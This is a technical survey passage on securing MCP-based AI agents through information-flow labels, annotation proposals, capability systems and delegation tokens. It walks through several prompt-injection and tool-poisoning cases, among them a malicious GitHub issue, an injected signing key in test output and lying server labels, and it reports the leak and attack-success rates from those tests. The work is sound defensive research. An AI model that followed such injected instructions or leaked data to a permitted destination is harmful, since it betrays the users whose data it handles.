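CaMeL and FIDES defend against hostile data but assume that the tools are honest. Their planners read tool descriptions as trusted text, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude tool poisoning. In MCP, an attacker may have written the description. The adding tool that Invariant Labs poisoned would put its instructions directly into the context that these designs try to keep free of hostile text.

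A host could label unfamiliar descriptions as untrusted, but the planner would then begin every session with an untrusted context. Showing the planner only reviewed descriptions, and rejecting any later change to them, would be more practical. The server would still need isolation, since its hidden code can keep data between calls, where the host can't label it. Both designs also assume that someone has labelled the data correctly.

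### Influence that leaves no copied text

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing methods miss much of the influence untrusted data has on an agent. A model may paraphrase a web page without keeping any of its phrases. An email may lead the agent to call a tool without any of the email's text appearing in the call. An agent may save a document in its memory and use it days later in another session.

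NeuroTaint examines the log after an agent has finished. It first looks for copied or reworded text by checking for exact markers, overlapping phrases and similarity in meaning. If it finds none, it replaces the suspect source with neutral text and uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the same call. If not, it reports that the source influenced the call. It also saves the record of sources between sessions.

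Cai and colleagues tested it on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, an untrusted source influenced a sensitive tool call.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Influences found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Found where only the agent's decision was affected, out of 40 | 37 | 17 |

We can learn little from these figures about FIDES as Costa and colleagues designed it, because the baseline looks for a known path from a source to a sensitive tool. FIDES labels each of the model's responses with the join of the labels of everything in the context, so it doesn't need to find copied text or work out why the model made a decision. The planner's next decision is untrusted if the planner has read an untrusted email, but an email still hidden in a variable can't have influenced the planner.

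The baseline also flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, not even a harmless scenario, which suggests it wasn't working properly there. Those four frameworks account for 40 of its 92 misses.

Conservative labelling is weaker for data kept in memory, because it works across sessions only if the host stores each label with the data and restores it later. If a memory tool returns the text without its label, the data loses that protection.

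The larger problem is over-tainting. A label shows only that a source could have influenced an action. A strictly conservative system would therefore block the action or show another consent prompt in many harmless runs where an agent reads a web page and then writes an unrelated report. NeuroTaint raises far fewer false alarms, but it works after the event and missed 13 of the 200 influences, so it is better suited to investigating incidents than to preventing them.

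Costa and colleagues cite a possible compromise from earlier research. The host estimates which messages influenced an answer, then has the model answer again using only those messages. The new answer needs only their labels, which may be less strict. But the host chooses the messages after processing the untrusted ones, so an attacker may be able to influence the choice.

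## Putting sensitivity and trust labels into the protocol

CaMeL and FIDES depend on correct labels, which researchers wrote by hand for the benchmark tests. In an open ecosystem, much of an agent's data comes from servers that strangers wrote. A server often has the best information about how sensitive its data is, since it can check whether a file is public or who may open a record. But a malicious server can supply false labels. Several proposals would build labels into MCP, and the value of those labels depends largely on who writes them.

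### Four hints that a host can't verify

MCP has had a simple kind of label since March 2025. A server can add annotations to a tool definition, including four true-or-false hints about what the tool does:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false |
| `destructiveHint` | It may delete or overwrite things | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
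| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside systems, such as the web | true |

The defaults treat any tool without hints as the worst case, to encourage developers to add hints. Dumbris (2026), who develops a proxy for MCP traffic, reports in *MCP Tool Annotations* that most haven't. Hosts also differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

Dumbris reports that Claude Code uses the read-only hint to decide which tools can run at the same time, while VS Code Copilot uses it to skip confirmation prompts. The second use is risky because a server could avoid the prompt by marking a file-deleting tool as read-only.

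The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted "unless they come from trusted servers", but leaves each host to decide which servers to trust. The protocol's maintainers acknowledged in March 2026 that most hosts trust any server the user has installed. The rule therefore excludes almost no servers, because the user has installed every server the host talks to.

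The maintainers saw the problem when they first discussed the hints. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the information would be very useful if a host could trust it, but wondered what a host could do with a flag it knew was unreliable. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who wrote the change that introduced annotations, argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. As a compromise, the specification makes every annotation a hint and lets each host decide how much weight to give it. Hosmer's position remains in the documentation for the official C# software kit, where Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* tells hosts never to base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

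Hosmer's argument was stronger on security. If an unknown server labels its tool destructive, the label adds nothing because the host would have assumed that anyway, and the host has no reason to trust a label that says the tool is harmless. The hints are useful only when the host already has some other reason to trust the server.

Even when hints are truthful, a host can't use them to recognise the lethal trifecta, because none of them marks private data and `openWorldHint` covers both a web search that brings in hostile text and an email tool that sends data out. The hints also describe the tool rather than its results, so a file reader has the same hints whether it returns a press release or a salary sheet.

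### SEP-1913: labels on results

SEP-1913, a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, puts labels on the data itself. Morrow's draft of November 2025, summarised in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, lets a server attach five annotations to a result:

- `sensitiveHint` gives the data's sensitivity as low, medium or high.
- `privateHint` marks private data.
- `openWorldHint` marks data from outside sources, which may contain an attacker's text.
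- `maliciousActivityHint` warns of a suspected attack.
- `attribution` records where the data came from.

A server can also label individual items within a result, such as the hits in a search. The host combines the labels over a session. Dumbris describes the rules: sensitivity can rise but never fall, a true-or-false flag stays true once any result has set it, and attributions accumulate. If the session's sensitivity is *s* and a new result has sensitivity *r*, then

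*s*ₙₑw = max(*s*, *r*).

Suppose an agent is working on a bug report and a customer's complaint about prices:

| Step | Labels on the result | Labels on the session |
|---|---|---|
| Read a public bug report | low, open-world | low, open-world |
| Read an internal price sheet | high, private | high, private, open-world |
| Look up an exchange rate | low, open-world | high, private, open-world |

The agent now tries to post a public comment. If the host has a policy against sending private data to open-world tools, it compares the session's labels with the hint on the posting tool, then blocks the call or asks the user. The session's labels did not drop after the harmless exchange rate result, so an attacker can't clear them with a fake "low" result. But the host would also stop a comment that had nothing to do with the price sheet. This is the over-tainting problem again, and the simplest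 way for the user to avoid it is to start a new session.

The host can also attach the labels to its requests, which would let an honest mail server refuse to send private data to an outsider. But a dishonest server would learn from the labels that the user had just handled something sensitive.

The "session" here has to be the host's own record of the conversation. The July 2026 release removed sessions from the protocol (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026), so a label can no longer belong to a connection. This change does little harm to SEP-1913, since a conversation usually involves several servers and only the host has access to all of them.

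### Rival proposals and where they stand

At least six other proposals would change MCP's annotations. The statuses below are the latest the maintainers gave, in March 2026 for the three single flags and in April for the rest.

| Proposal | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1913 | Trust and sensitivity labels on requests and results | Draft |
| SEP-1862 | A check before a call, so annotations can depend on that call | Draft |
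| SEP-1984 | A broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces | Draft |
| SEP-2417 | Model preferences for tools | Draft |
| SEP-1561 | `unsafeOutputHint` | Proposal |
| SEP-1560 | `secretHint` | Proposal |
| SEP-1487 | `trustedHint` | Proposal |

SEP-1862, also by Morrow, would help with tools that can either read or delete, depending on their arguments. Such a tool must currently always have the more alarming hint. But if the check includes the arguments, a malicious server receives any secrets in them before the host has decided whether to make the call.

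"Draft" means that a proposal has a sponsor and is under informal review, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*. The three single-flag proposals had not reached that stage in March, and the protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* did not list them as active in April. They may since have lapsed for lack of a sponsor. The charter set up an interest group, led by Morrow and Reichel, to consider the competing ideas together, but the group can only make recommendations.

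None of the seven has become part of MCP. The July 2026 release added no tool annotations, and the Model Context Protocol index, with entries up to October, lists none of these proposals as accepted or final. The November 2026 Model Context Protocol roadmap does not include trust or sensitivity labels among its priorities. The only annotation work it prioritizes concerns existing marks for content's audience and importance, which the maintainers may deprecate because few developers use them. Review for the next release, due on 30 March 2027, closes in mid-January, so SEP-1913 will probably miss it.

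### Is SEP-1913 a hint or a contract?

In March 2026 the maintainers published some tentative questions for judging new annotations. One is whether the annotation is a hint, which informs a decision, or a contract, which enforces one. A hint should still be useful if some servers get it wrong. If a proposal works only when its annotation is true, the maintainers want it in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime instead.

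SEP-1913 has elements of both. A label that makes the host more careful works as a hint. If an honest server marks a salary sheet as private, the host can protect it. If another server omits the label, the user is no worse off than today, as long as the host doesn't treat unlabeled data as safe.

A host can safely relax its checks because of a label only if the label is true. An attacker could mark hostile text from their search server as closed-world, or label their tool as sending nothing outside. A host that trusts either label may allow the theft that the labels were supposed to prevent. Morrow's draft is meant to let hosts and servers "enforce trust boundaries", a phrase that implies binding commitments.

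The host applies the rule that session labels never fall, without help from any server. A malicious server can mislabel its own data, but it can't remove a label that an earlier result put on the session. The host can therefore guarantee that labels propagate, but not that the labels servers supply are correct.

SEP-1913 does better on two of the maintainers' other questions, because it changes what a host does and helps the host reason about tools in combination. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, had complained that an early draft of what became SEP-1984 would not change what a host does.

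### What GitHub's labels show

The maintainers also advise developers to try ideas in `_meta`, an existing field for extra information, before proposing a change to the protocol. Microsoft and GitHub have done this with a prototype from the FIDES team. In Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, servers put integrity and confidentiality labels in `_meta`, and hosts that don't recognise the labels ignore them. GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, has experimental support for the labels. It keeps a label for its whole context and enforces policies for selected GitHub tools, but not yet for other MCP servers.

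The documentation for GitHub's labelling code, pkg.go.dev's *ifc*, explains the choices tool by tool. The code labels files from a public repository as public and untrusted, because anyone can propose a change to them, and files from a private repository as private and trusted, because only collaborators can change them. A repository's collaborator list is always private, even if the repository is public, and so is any result that includes an unpublished release. An outsider could hardly infer these last two rules from a tool's name, which is a good argument for having servers write the labels.

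Honest experts can still disagree about labels. Microsoft describes issues (bug reports and requests) from private repositories as trusted, while GitHub's documentation treats all issues as untrusted because an attacker may control their text. GitHub's choice is safer because a collaborator might paste a customer's email into a private issue, including any instructions hidden in it.

GitHub also departs from SEP-1913 by giving a whole set of search results one label, so a single private hit makes the whole set private. Once the model has read all the hits together, it can copy text from any of them into its next message, so a "public" label on one item would give false reassurance. Separate labels help only if the host can keep the items apart, for example by storing them in variables as FIDES does.

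For servers without labels, Microsoft offers a gateway, a program that sits between the host and its servers and adds them. Someone has to write a description of each tool's output and a function that works out the labels, and either write a policy or choose a built-in one. Inferring policies from MCP's existing hints takes less work. Microsoft suggests always allowing tools marked as read-only and closed-world, and allowing read-only, open-world tools only when their arguments are public. This is reasonable for a company's own servers, but it would let an attacker who runs a third-party server choose the policy by setting two flags.

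### SAMOS: labels at a gateway

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes a simpler gateway called SAMOS. Each tool has two confidentiality labels, one for the data it reads and one for the places it writes to, and each label is either high or low. The tool's developer or the administrator who deploys it sets the labels, and the administrator can override the developer's choices. Optional annotations list the network addresses, files, programs and other resources the tool needs.

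Ntousakis tested SAMOS on a published attack against GitHub's MCP server. A user asks an agent to deal with the issues in a public repository. One issue, written by the attacker, tells the agent to read all the author's repositories and add personal information about the author to the public README file. The defence works as follows:

1. The agent lists the public issues through the gateway, which labels the session low.
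2. The model reads the malicious issue and tries to open a file in a private repository.
3. The gateway sees a request for high-confidentiality data from a low session and blocks it.

SAMOS blocked the attack, and Ntousakis reports that the server kept its original functionality. The evaluation consists of this single case study and includes no figures for other attacks, completed tasks or delay.

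The case also shows that one fixed label can't describe a tool that reads both public and private files, as the GitHub tool does. Ntousakis suggests either splitting it into two tools or having it report each file's confidentiality, which amounts to labelling results. The gateway also blocks the private read itself, whereas FIDES would allow the read and restrict what the agent could publish afterwards. The gateway's rule would obstruct a developer who wanted to fix a publicly reported bug in private code.

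SAMOS has no integrity label, so it treats public data as untrusted. That works for this attack but not for a mailbox, where the data is private but strangers write much of it. An email with injected instructions could still lead an agent to delete messages or misuse another confidential tool, because neither action moves data from high to low confidentiality.

SAMOS also assumes that tools behave correctly and aren't built to leak data. Ntousakis recognises that some tools are malicious and proposes turning the resource annotations into container restrictions, so that a tool for adding numbers would have no network access. But if the malicious developer writes those annotations, they can request network access for the adding tool. The protection then depends on an administrator noticing the request, as it does with AgentBound's manifests.

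### When the label is wrong

The possible sources of labels fail in different ways:

| Who writes the label | If they make a mistake | If they lie or are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Server developer | Data from that server may leak | Hostile text passes as trusted, or an attacker's tool passes as a safe recipient |
| Registry | Every host that relies on the registry repeats the mistake | An attacker can mislabel many servers at once |
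| Administrator | One organisation is affected | An insider can weaken that organisation's rules |
| Host, by inference | It blocks harmless work if it guesses cautiously, and leaks data if it doesn't | A server can mislead it by behaving well while observed |

A registry could label each tool carefully once, on behalf of many users. *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*, by the software company Stacklok, argues that reliable labels let an organisation set rules for combinations of tools without assuming the worst about each one. But a registry has no access to the user's data, so it can label a tool as reading email but can't identify which emails are confidential. Its labels, like certificates, also go out of date when a server changes.

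Administrators know their own organisation's data and have little reason to mislabel it, so they are probably the best source of labels for a company with a few dozen approved tools. Someone who installs a server at home has no administrator and would have to write the labels or accept another person's.

A host can infer labels from facts it already has, such as whether a server is remote or requires a login. Microsoft suggests treating results from open-world tools as untrusted and results from tools that need a login as private. Dumbris proposes monitoring what a tool does at runtime and flagging any change in its annotations. Runtime monitoring works better for local servers, because the host can't observe where a remote server forwards data. The host should therefore treat every remote server run by a stranger as an outside recipient, regardless of its `openWorldHint` value.

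These sources can work together if the host lets an untrusted server make a label stricter but never looser. For a result *x* from such a server, the host would use

ℓ(*x*) = ℓ_host(*x*) ⊔ ℓ_server(*x*),

where ⊔ is again the join. Only an administrator, or a registry the host trusts, could replace the host's cautious guess with something more permissive. A malicious server could still mark everything as highly sensitive, blocking the user's work or causing so many prompts that the user stops reading them. The host can limit this nuisance by recording which server supplied each label, so the user can find the culprit and remove it.

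## Object capabilities in place of consent prompts

Labels restrict where data can go after an agent has read it. A host can also give the agent less power, so that no text it reads can lead it to open a private file or write to a stranger. The classic way to do this is with capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each name a resource and carry the right to use it.

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn set out the idea in 1966 for computers that many people shared. In their design, every computation has a list of capabilities, which it can change only through the operating system. A program uses a file by giving the number of an entry in its own list, so it has no way to refer to a file that isn't on the list.

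### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a file called STAT in the directory SYSX, so staff had given the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, BILL, which was also in SYSX. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

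Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to other directories, but people had good reasons to want that. It could reject file names in SYSX, but someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could reject the name BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and the programmers would have to update the compiler whenever someone added one. Tymshare tried letting the compiler declare whether it was using its own authority or the user's. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

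The compiler had power from two sources and no way to keep them apart. With capabilities, it would hold one reference to STAT and receive another from the user for the debugging output:

| | Access lists | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| What the user supplies | The name of BILL | A reference to a file the user may write to |
| What the system checks | Whether the compiler may write to BILL | Nothing further, since the reference is the permission |
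| Result | The compiler overwrites the bills | The user has no reference to BILL, so can't supply one |

An access list is attached to a resource and states which accounts may use it. If a table of permissions has a row for each program and a column for each file, access lists store the columns and capability lists store the rows. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that the two approaches also differ in how a program refers to a file, which the table leaves out. With access lists, the name and the permission come from different places, and an attacker can exploit this separation by supplying only the name.

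They also explain that capabilities spread only through existing references. If Alice wants to give Bob her reference to Carol, she must already have references to both. Two groups of programs with no reference between them can therefore never acquire one, so a designer can work out in advance the most a program could ever reach.

Gutmann (2015), replying to the paper on a cryptography mailing list, complained that anyone can "demolish" myths with carefully chosen examples and solutions that needn't work in practice. Hardy reports that his capability systems performed very well and were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, but he was an architect at the company that made them. The major desktop systems all kept access lists.

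### Choosing a file as a way of granting it

People already grant capabilities without noticing. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005), in *The Structure of Authority*, compare two Unix commands that copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The `cp` program receives two file names and has to open the files itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. For `cat`, the command shell opens the two files and passes it the open connections, so `cat` could do its job with no other access to the disk.

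A file picker can work like the second command. When the program requests a file, the operating system shows its own picker, which the program can't read or control. The user chooses a file, and the system passes the program a reference to that file only. Capability designers call this picker a powerbox. It makes a consent prompt unnecessary because the choice already shows what the user wants. It is also harder to use without thinking, since it has no "yes" button to press out of habit.

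Polaris, an experimental system from HP Labs, ran each ordinary Windows program in a separate account with almost no access. When a user opened a spreadsheet, Polaris gave Excel permission to edit that file. According to Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, users regularly kept macros enabled because a malicious macro could no longer access much.

*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the method to cameras, location, contacts and other resources. An app leaves space on its screen for a system button, such as a camera button. Pressing it takes the picture and permits the app to have it. The system ignores simulated clicks and activates the button only after it has been fully visible in one place for 200 milliseconds, so that an app can't move it under a user's finger as they tap.

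The researchers examined 100 popular Android apps and found that 91 needed access only in direct response to something the user did. After allowing for scheduled tasks and a few redesigned screens, they found that only five needed permanent access. They also judged that the design would have prevented 36 of 44 known Chrome flaws and 25 of 26 Firefox flaws involving users' own resources, though they based this on bug reports rather than a test with attackers.

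A dishonest app can still mislead people about what a button is for. Roesner and colleagues give the example of a noughts-and-crosses game that uses location buttons as its circles. Developers also have to adopt the system's buttons, which *AWare*, a later paper on protecting cameras and microphones, lists as a drawback.

The Android result applies only partly to agents. People use agents to avoid pressing the buttons that trigger nearly everything a phone app does, so they have to make most of their choices at the start of the task.

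### Sending a report to Ana

Suppose a user wants an agent to send a report to Ana. In an ordinary MCP set-up, the model has one tool that opens any file and another that emails anyone. With capabilities, the user attaches the report through a trusted picker and chooses Ana from the address book. The host then gives the model two references and a single function:

```
file_1     the report (read only)
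person_1   Ana (one message)

send(person, file, covering_note)
```

A language model produces only text, so it can't hold an unforgeable reference. The host keeps the real references, and the model identifies one by writing `file_1`, much as a program in the 1966 design gave the number of an entry in its list. Writing `file_2` gives the model no access, because the host has no entry with that name.

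Now suppose the report contains hidden instructions from an attacker:

| What the hidden text demands | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Send the report to the attacker | Impossible, as the only recipient is Ana |
| Attach the user's SSH key | Impossible, as the model has no reference to it |
| Delete the report | Impossible, as the reference is read-only |
| Send Ana fifty messages | Impossible after the first |
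| Tell Ana that the company's bank details have changed | Possible |
| Send nothing and report success | Possible |

The user sees no consent prompt in any of these cases. The remaining attacks misuse permissions the user did grant. The false bank details could be the most costly item in the table, and capabilities do not stop them because the covering note is free text and Ana is a permitted recipient.

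Ana's address, like Bob's in the CaMeL example, has to come from a trustworthy source. If the user types only "Ana", the host should look her up in the address book rather than let the model search the mailbox. If the address book lists two Anas, the host should ask the user which one they mean.

When a task needs a whole folder, the model has to name files inside it, and checking those names as text is risky. One contributor to the mailing-list thread *String processing errors* (2026) gives the example of a model supplying `/data/../etc/passwd`, which begins with the permitted folder but leads to the system's list of accounts. Another contributor suggests opening `/data` once and having the operating system resolve every name from there, with an option on Linux and FreeBSD that refuses any path leading outside the folder.

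### Capabilities that a type checker can follow

A host with a single `send` function is safe partly because it does so little. Many agents now write short programs that combine several tools, and a program could pass a reference on or keep it for later. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, by Martin Odersky and colleagues, describes TACIT, an MCP server that receives Scala code from agents and checks it before it runs.

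In TACIT, a capability is an ordinary variable, and the type of every function records which capabilities the function can use. An agent might read a file like this:

```
requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  fs.access("report.txt").read()
}
```

The variable `fs` gives access to `/data` and is valid only inside the braces. If the agent's code stores `fs` and uses it afterwards, the compiler rejects the program. The compiler also rejects language features, such as unchecked type conversions, that could hide a capability from the checker.

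Confidential files arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent's code can transform the contents, but only with a function that has no capabilities at all:

```
secret.map(text => text.toUpperCase)            // accepted
secret.map(text => { out.write(text); text })   // rejected
```

The second line fails because its function uses `out`, a file the agent may write to. An agent can therefore be allowed to read a secret and to write elsewhere, but still be unable to write the secret there. If it prints the secret, the model receives a row of asterisks while the user sees the real text. A separate trusted model can summarise the contents, and the summary stays in the wrapper.

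Odersky and colleagues tested this on a software project with a folder of secrets. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injection attacks and added 11 prompts in which the user asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them:

| Trials in which a secret leaked | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Injection attacks, no wrapper (120) | 0 | 3 |
| Malicious user prompts, no wrapper (11) | 2 | 8 |
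| All trials, with wrapper (131) | 0 | 0 |

Sonnet resisted the injection attacks even without the wrapper, so those results are weak evidence of the wrapper's value for that model. The malicious prompts provide stronger evidence, since both models leaked secrets when a user asked persuasively. The main argument for TACIT is the type checker, whose protection doesn't depend on how easily a model can be fooled.

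Writing typed programs didn't make the agents noticeably less capable. On simulated customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On real software bugs, the one model tested solved 41.7% with typed programs and 43.3% with ordinary tool calls.

TACIT doesn't cover signals sent through timing, and its guarantee doesn't extend to outside programs the agent starts, because the type checker can't inspect them. It also protects only what passes through it, so a host that connects TACIT but leaves the agent its usual file and email tools gains very little. The shared code is about 1,000 lines, with a few hundred more for each new set of tools, and it depends on a Scala feature that is still experimental. *LACUNA* (2026) builds on the same feature. Its programs leave gaps for a model to fill with code, which can use only the capabilities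 visible at the gap.

### A separate set of permissions for each agent

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which needs no special programming language and is meant for coding agents that divide a job among several helpers. In the paper's example, a developer asks for a fix to some failing tests. One agent coordinates, a runner executes the tests, and a patcher edits the source code. An attacker has altered a test so that its output includes an official-looking notice that the signing key has changed, with an instruction to write the new one into `src/auth/keys.py`. If the key were written there, anyone who knew it could forge logins.

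CapScope deals with this in three steps:

1. Before any agent reads the project, a model receives only the developer's request and the project's file names, and predicts which files and commands the job will need. The host fixes this as the upper limit for the whole task.
2. When the coordinator starts a helper, it requests permissions for it. The host grants only those within the limit.
3. The host checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

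The runner can read and run tests but can't edit source code, so the host blocks its attempt to change the key. A single policy for the whole task couldn't block that attempt, because the patcher needs to edit source code.

Bouras and colleagues ran five small repair jobs, with the injection in five different places, three times under each policy:

| Policy | Attack succeeded (of 75) | Repair completed (of 75) | Average time |
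|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One policy written for each task | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The forbidden list was almost useless, since the attacks were ordinary edits and commands inside the project. Under CapScope the model still attempted the injected action in 34 runs, so the improvement came from blocking calls, not from the model becoming less susceptible to injection. These attempts also explain some of the extra time, because agents often repeated a call after the host refused it. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit.

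All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file that coding agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues trace such failures to permissions that were too broad for the helper's job, or to injected text that influenced which permissions the coordinator requested. Seven repairs failed, two of them because the initial prediction had left out a necessary permission.

The experiments used small Python projects and a single, fairly weak model, so the exact rates won't carry over. A more serious limitation is that running tests means running the project's code. The attacker who altered the test in the example could make it overwrite the key file when the runner executes it, without having to fool an agent. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that permitted commands can run hostile code and say that a sandbox is still necessary.

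CapScope isn't a strict object-capability system, as the CapScope paper also points out. The model still requests files by name, and the host checks whether that agent may have them. This keeps names separate from permissions, which caused the confused deputy problem Hardy described, but the agent has far fewer permissions to misuse.

### A deputy that can't remember what its powers are for

Capabilities solved Hardy's problem because the compiler's fixed code always wrote statistics to one reference and debugging output to the other. Miller, Yee and Shapiro state that a program avoids confusion only if it keeps each capability tied to its intended purpose. A language model instead works out that purpose anew each time, from text that an attacker may have partly written.

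Suppose an agent has a reference to a salary file, because the user asked about the budget, and another that lets it reply to a supplier. The supplier's email contains a hidden request for the salaries. If the agent complies, it leaks the file using only calls it is permitted to make. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that no monitor that checks capabilities but ignores the content and amount of data can prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can observe.

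This objection is correct, and answering it requires measures beyond capabilities. A host can divide the work so that the agent reading the supplier's email has no reference to the salary file, as CapScope does with its runner and patcher. It can also track the data, as TACIT does. *DelegateGuard* itself recommends combining capabilities with content monitoring and explicit decisions to release data. Capabilities still make these measures easier to apply, because an agent with two references presents only one risky combination to check, while an agent with access to a whole disk and an open mailbox presents too many to list.

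Another difficulty is that nobody can say in advance which files an open-ended task such as "find out why sales fell" will require. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro raise this problem with fixed sandboxes and propose giving programs authority when someone designates a resource. That works well when a person is clicking on files. With an agent, the model usually identifies what is needed, so the host has to bring the user back to a picker or let a trusted component decide how much to grant. CapScope can ask the user to approve one extra permission, although the researchers turned this off for their tests. If such requests come every few minutes, the user is again approving prompts, and may stop reading these too.

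Some jobs need broad authority even when everyone knows what they involve. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro call the email program the worst case among everyday software, because it needs the address book, the encryption keys and the network all at once. They propose dividing the program internally so that its encryption library, for example, can't read the address book. An agent that manages a mailbox also needs to be divided, but a language model has no internal boundaries to enforce this, so the work has to be split between separate agents.

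Finally, existing tools expect ambient authority. A typical MCP file server takes a path as text and opens the file itself. The host can adapt such a server as Polaris adapted Excel, by running it in a container that holds only the chosen file. All code in the container, including any malicious library the server uses, still shares the same access. Hardy warned against such partial conversions because some systems suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro thought gradual adoption was possible and worthwhile, and that safety would improve as each old component was replaced. An open protocol with tens of thousands of published servers can realistically adopt capabilities only gradually.

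Object capabilities work less well for remote services. In the example with Ana, the host can fill in the recipient before it calls an ordinary mail server, so the model can write only to her. But the mail server still has access to the user's whole account, and if it is malicious, it can write to anyone. To limit the server too, its permission would have to be narrow, such as a signed token that the mail provider accepts for one message to one address.

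## Capability tokens that expire, narrow and can be revoked

On a single computer, the host can keep the real references and let the model use only their names. A permission sent to another company's server needs a different form, usually a token that server can check cryptographically. Ideally each holder could also pass on a weaker version of its token, which capability designers call attenuation.

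### Narrowing a token with macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it. Adding a caveat involves a keyed hash, or HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short value. Nobody can compute that value without the key or recover the key from it.

If *K* is the service's secret key, *id* is the token's identifier and *c*ᵢ is the *i*th caveat, then

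*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*) and *s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ).

The token contains the identifier, the caveats in readable form and only the last value of *s*, which serves as its signature. Suppose a mail provider issues a host a token for a user's whole account:

| Step | Caveat added | New signature |
|---|---|---|
| Host passes the token to an agent | `action = send` | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "action = send") |
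| Agent passes it to a sub-agent | `to = ana@example.com` | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "to = ana@example.com") |
| Sub-agent passes it to a mail tool | `time < 15:05` | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, "time < 15:05") |

The sub-agent can't remove Ana's address, because it would need *s*₁ to sign the shorter list and it received only *s*₂. Adding a caveat that allows everyone doesn't help either, since the provider requires every caveat to hold. When the mail tool uses the token, the provider recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the result with *s*₃ and checks the request against all three caveats. Even a malicious tool can therefore write only to Ana, and only until 15:05. (Limiting it to one message would take more, because the provider would have to keep count.)

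Passing on a narrower token is fast because it takes one hash and no network request. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) found in *CAPMAS* that it was 30 times faster than OAuth Token Exchange, in which an agent requests a new token from a central identity system at every step. But services in their design still need the central system to verify the final token, so that system has to be online when an agent uses the token.

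Checking a macaroon requires its secret key. If several companies' services shared that key to check tokens, any of them could also forge tokens, as *AIP* (2026) points out. Newer proposals use public-key signatures instead. In *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), a token names the tools an agent may call and limits their arguments, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check the whole delegation chain offline.

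### OAuth permissions tend to grow

MCP's optional authorization rules for remote servers use OAuth. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) usefully limits each token to one server. Within that server, the token's scopes usually name a kind of access, such as `files:read`, rather than a particular file or task. The holder can't narrow the token, because only the authorization server can issue one with fewer scopes.

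If the server doesn't specify which scopes a client needs, the client requests all the scopes the server lists. If it later needs another, it asks for a new token covering both the old scopes and the new one. An agent that reads files and later edits one therefore ends up with a token for both, so its access widens, whereas attenuation would narrow it. A client with a refresh token can also keep renewing its access after the task is over.

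Accumulating scopes has a practical purpose. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, the software company WunderGraph explains that its server followed the security advice and requested only the scope each operation needed. When a client did not keep its earlier scopes, this caused an endless loop of authorization requests. A separate token for each operation would avoid the loop without accumulating permissions in one token, but the client would have more tokens to manage.

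Revoking a broad token also disrupts every workflow that relies on it, as MCP's *Security Best Practices* warns. An operator who suspects a token has been stolen may therefore hesitate to revoke it.

### AgentCap: a token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) replaces standing permission with a short-lived, signed token for each tool call. The token specifies the agent, the action, the resource, the session, the agent's stated intent, an expiry time and the number of uses. In the paper's banking example, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and works once.

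A policy engine issues the token only if the call passes seven checks. The agent must not be suspended, and its trust score must be high enough. The tool must be in the catalogue, the policy must allow the stated intent for that tool, and sensitive arguments must come from an acceptable source. The agent must already hold any prerequisite permissions, such as permission to read the balance before making a payment, and the new permission must not complete a forbidden combination. A separate gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool server.

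AgentCap checks arguments because a narrow token can still authorise a theft. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and an injected instruction in a transaction record supplies the attacker's account number. The action is a payment, the intent is "pay bill" and the agent makes only one call, so the payment matches the token. AgentCap rejects it because the recipient appears only in untrusted text. If the user had also named that recipient, the payment would go through. The stated intent offers little protection here because the model writes it.

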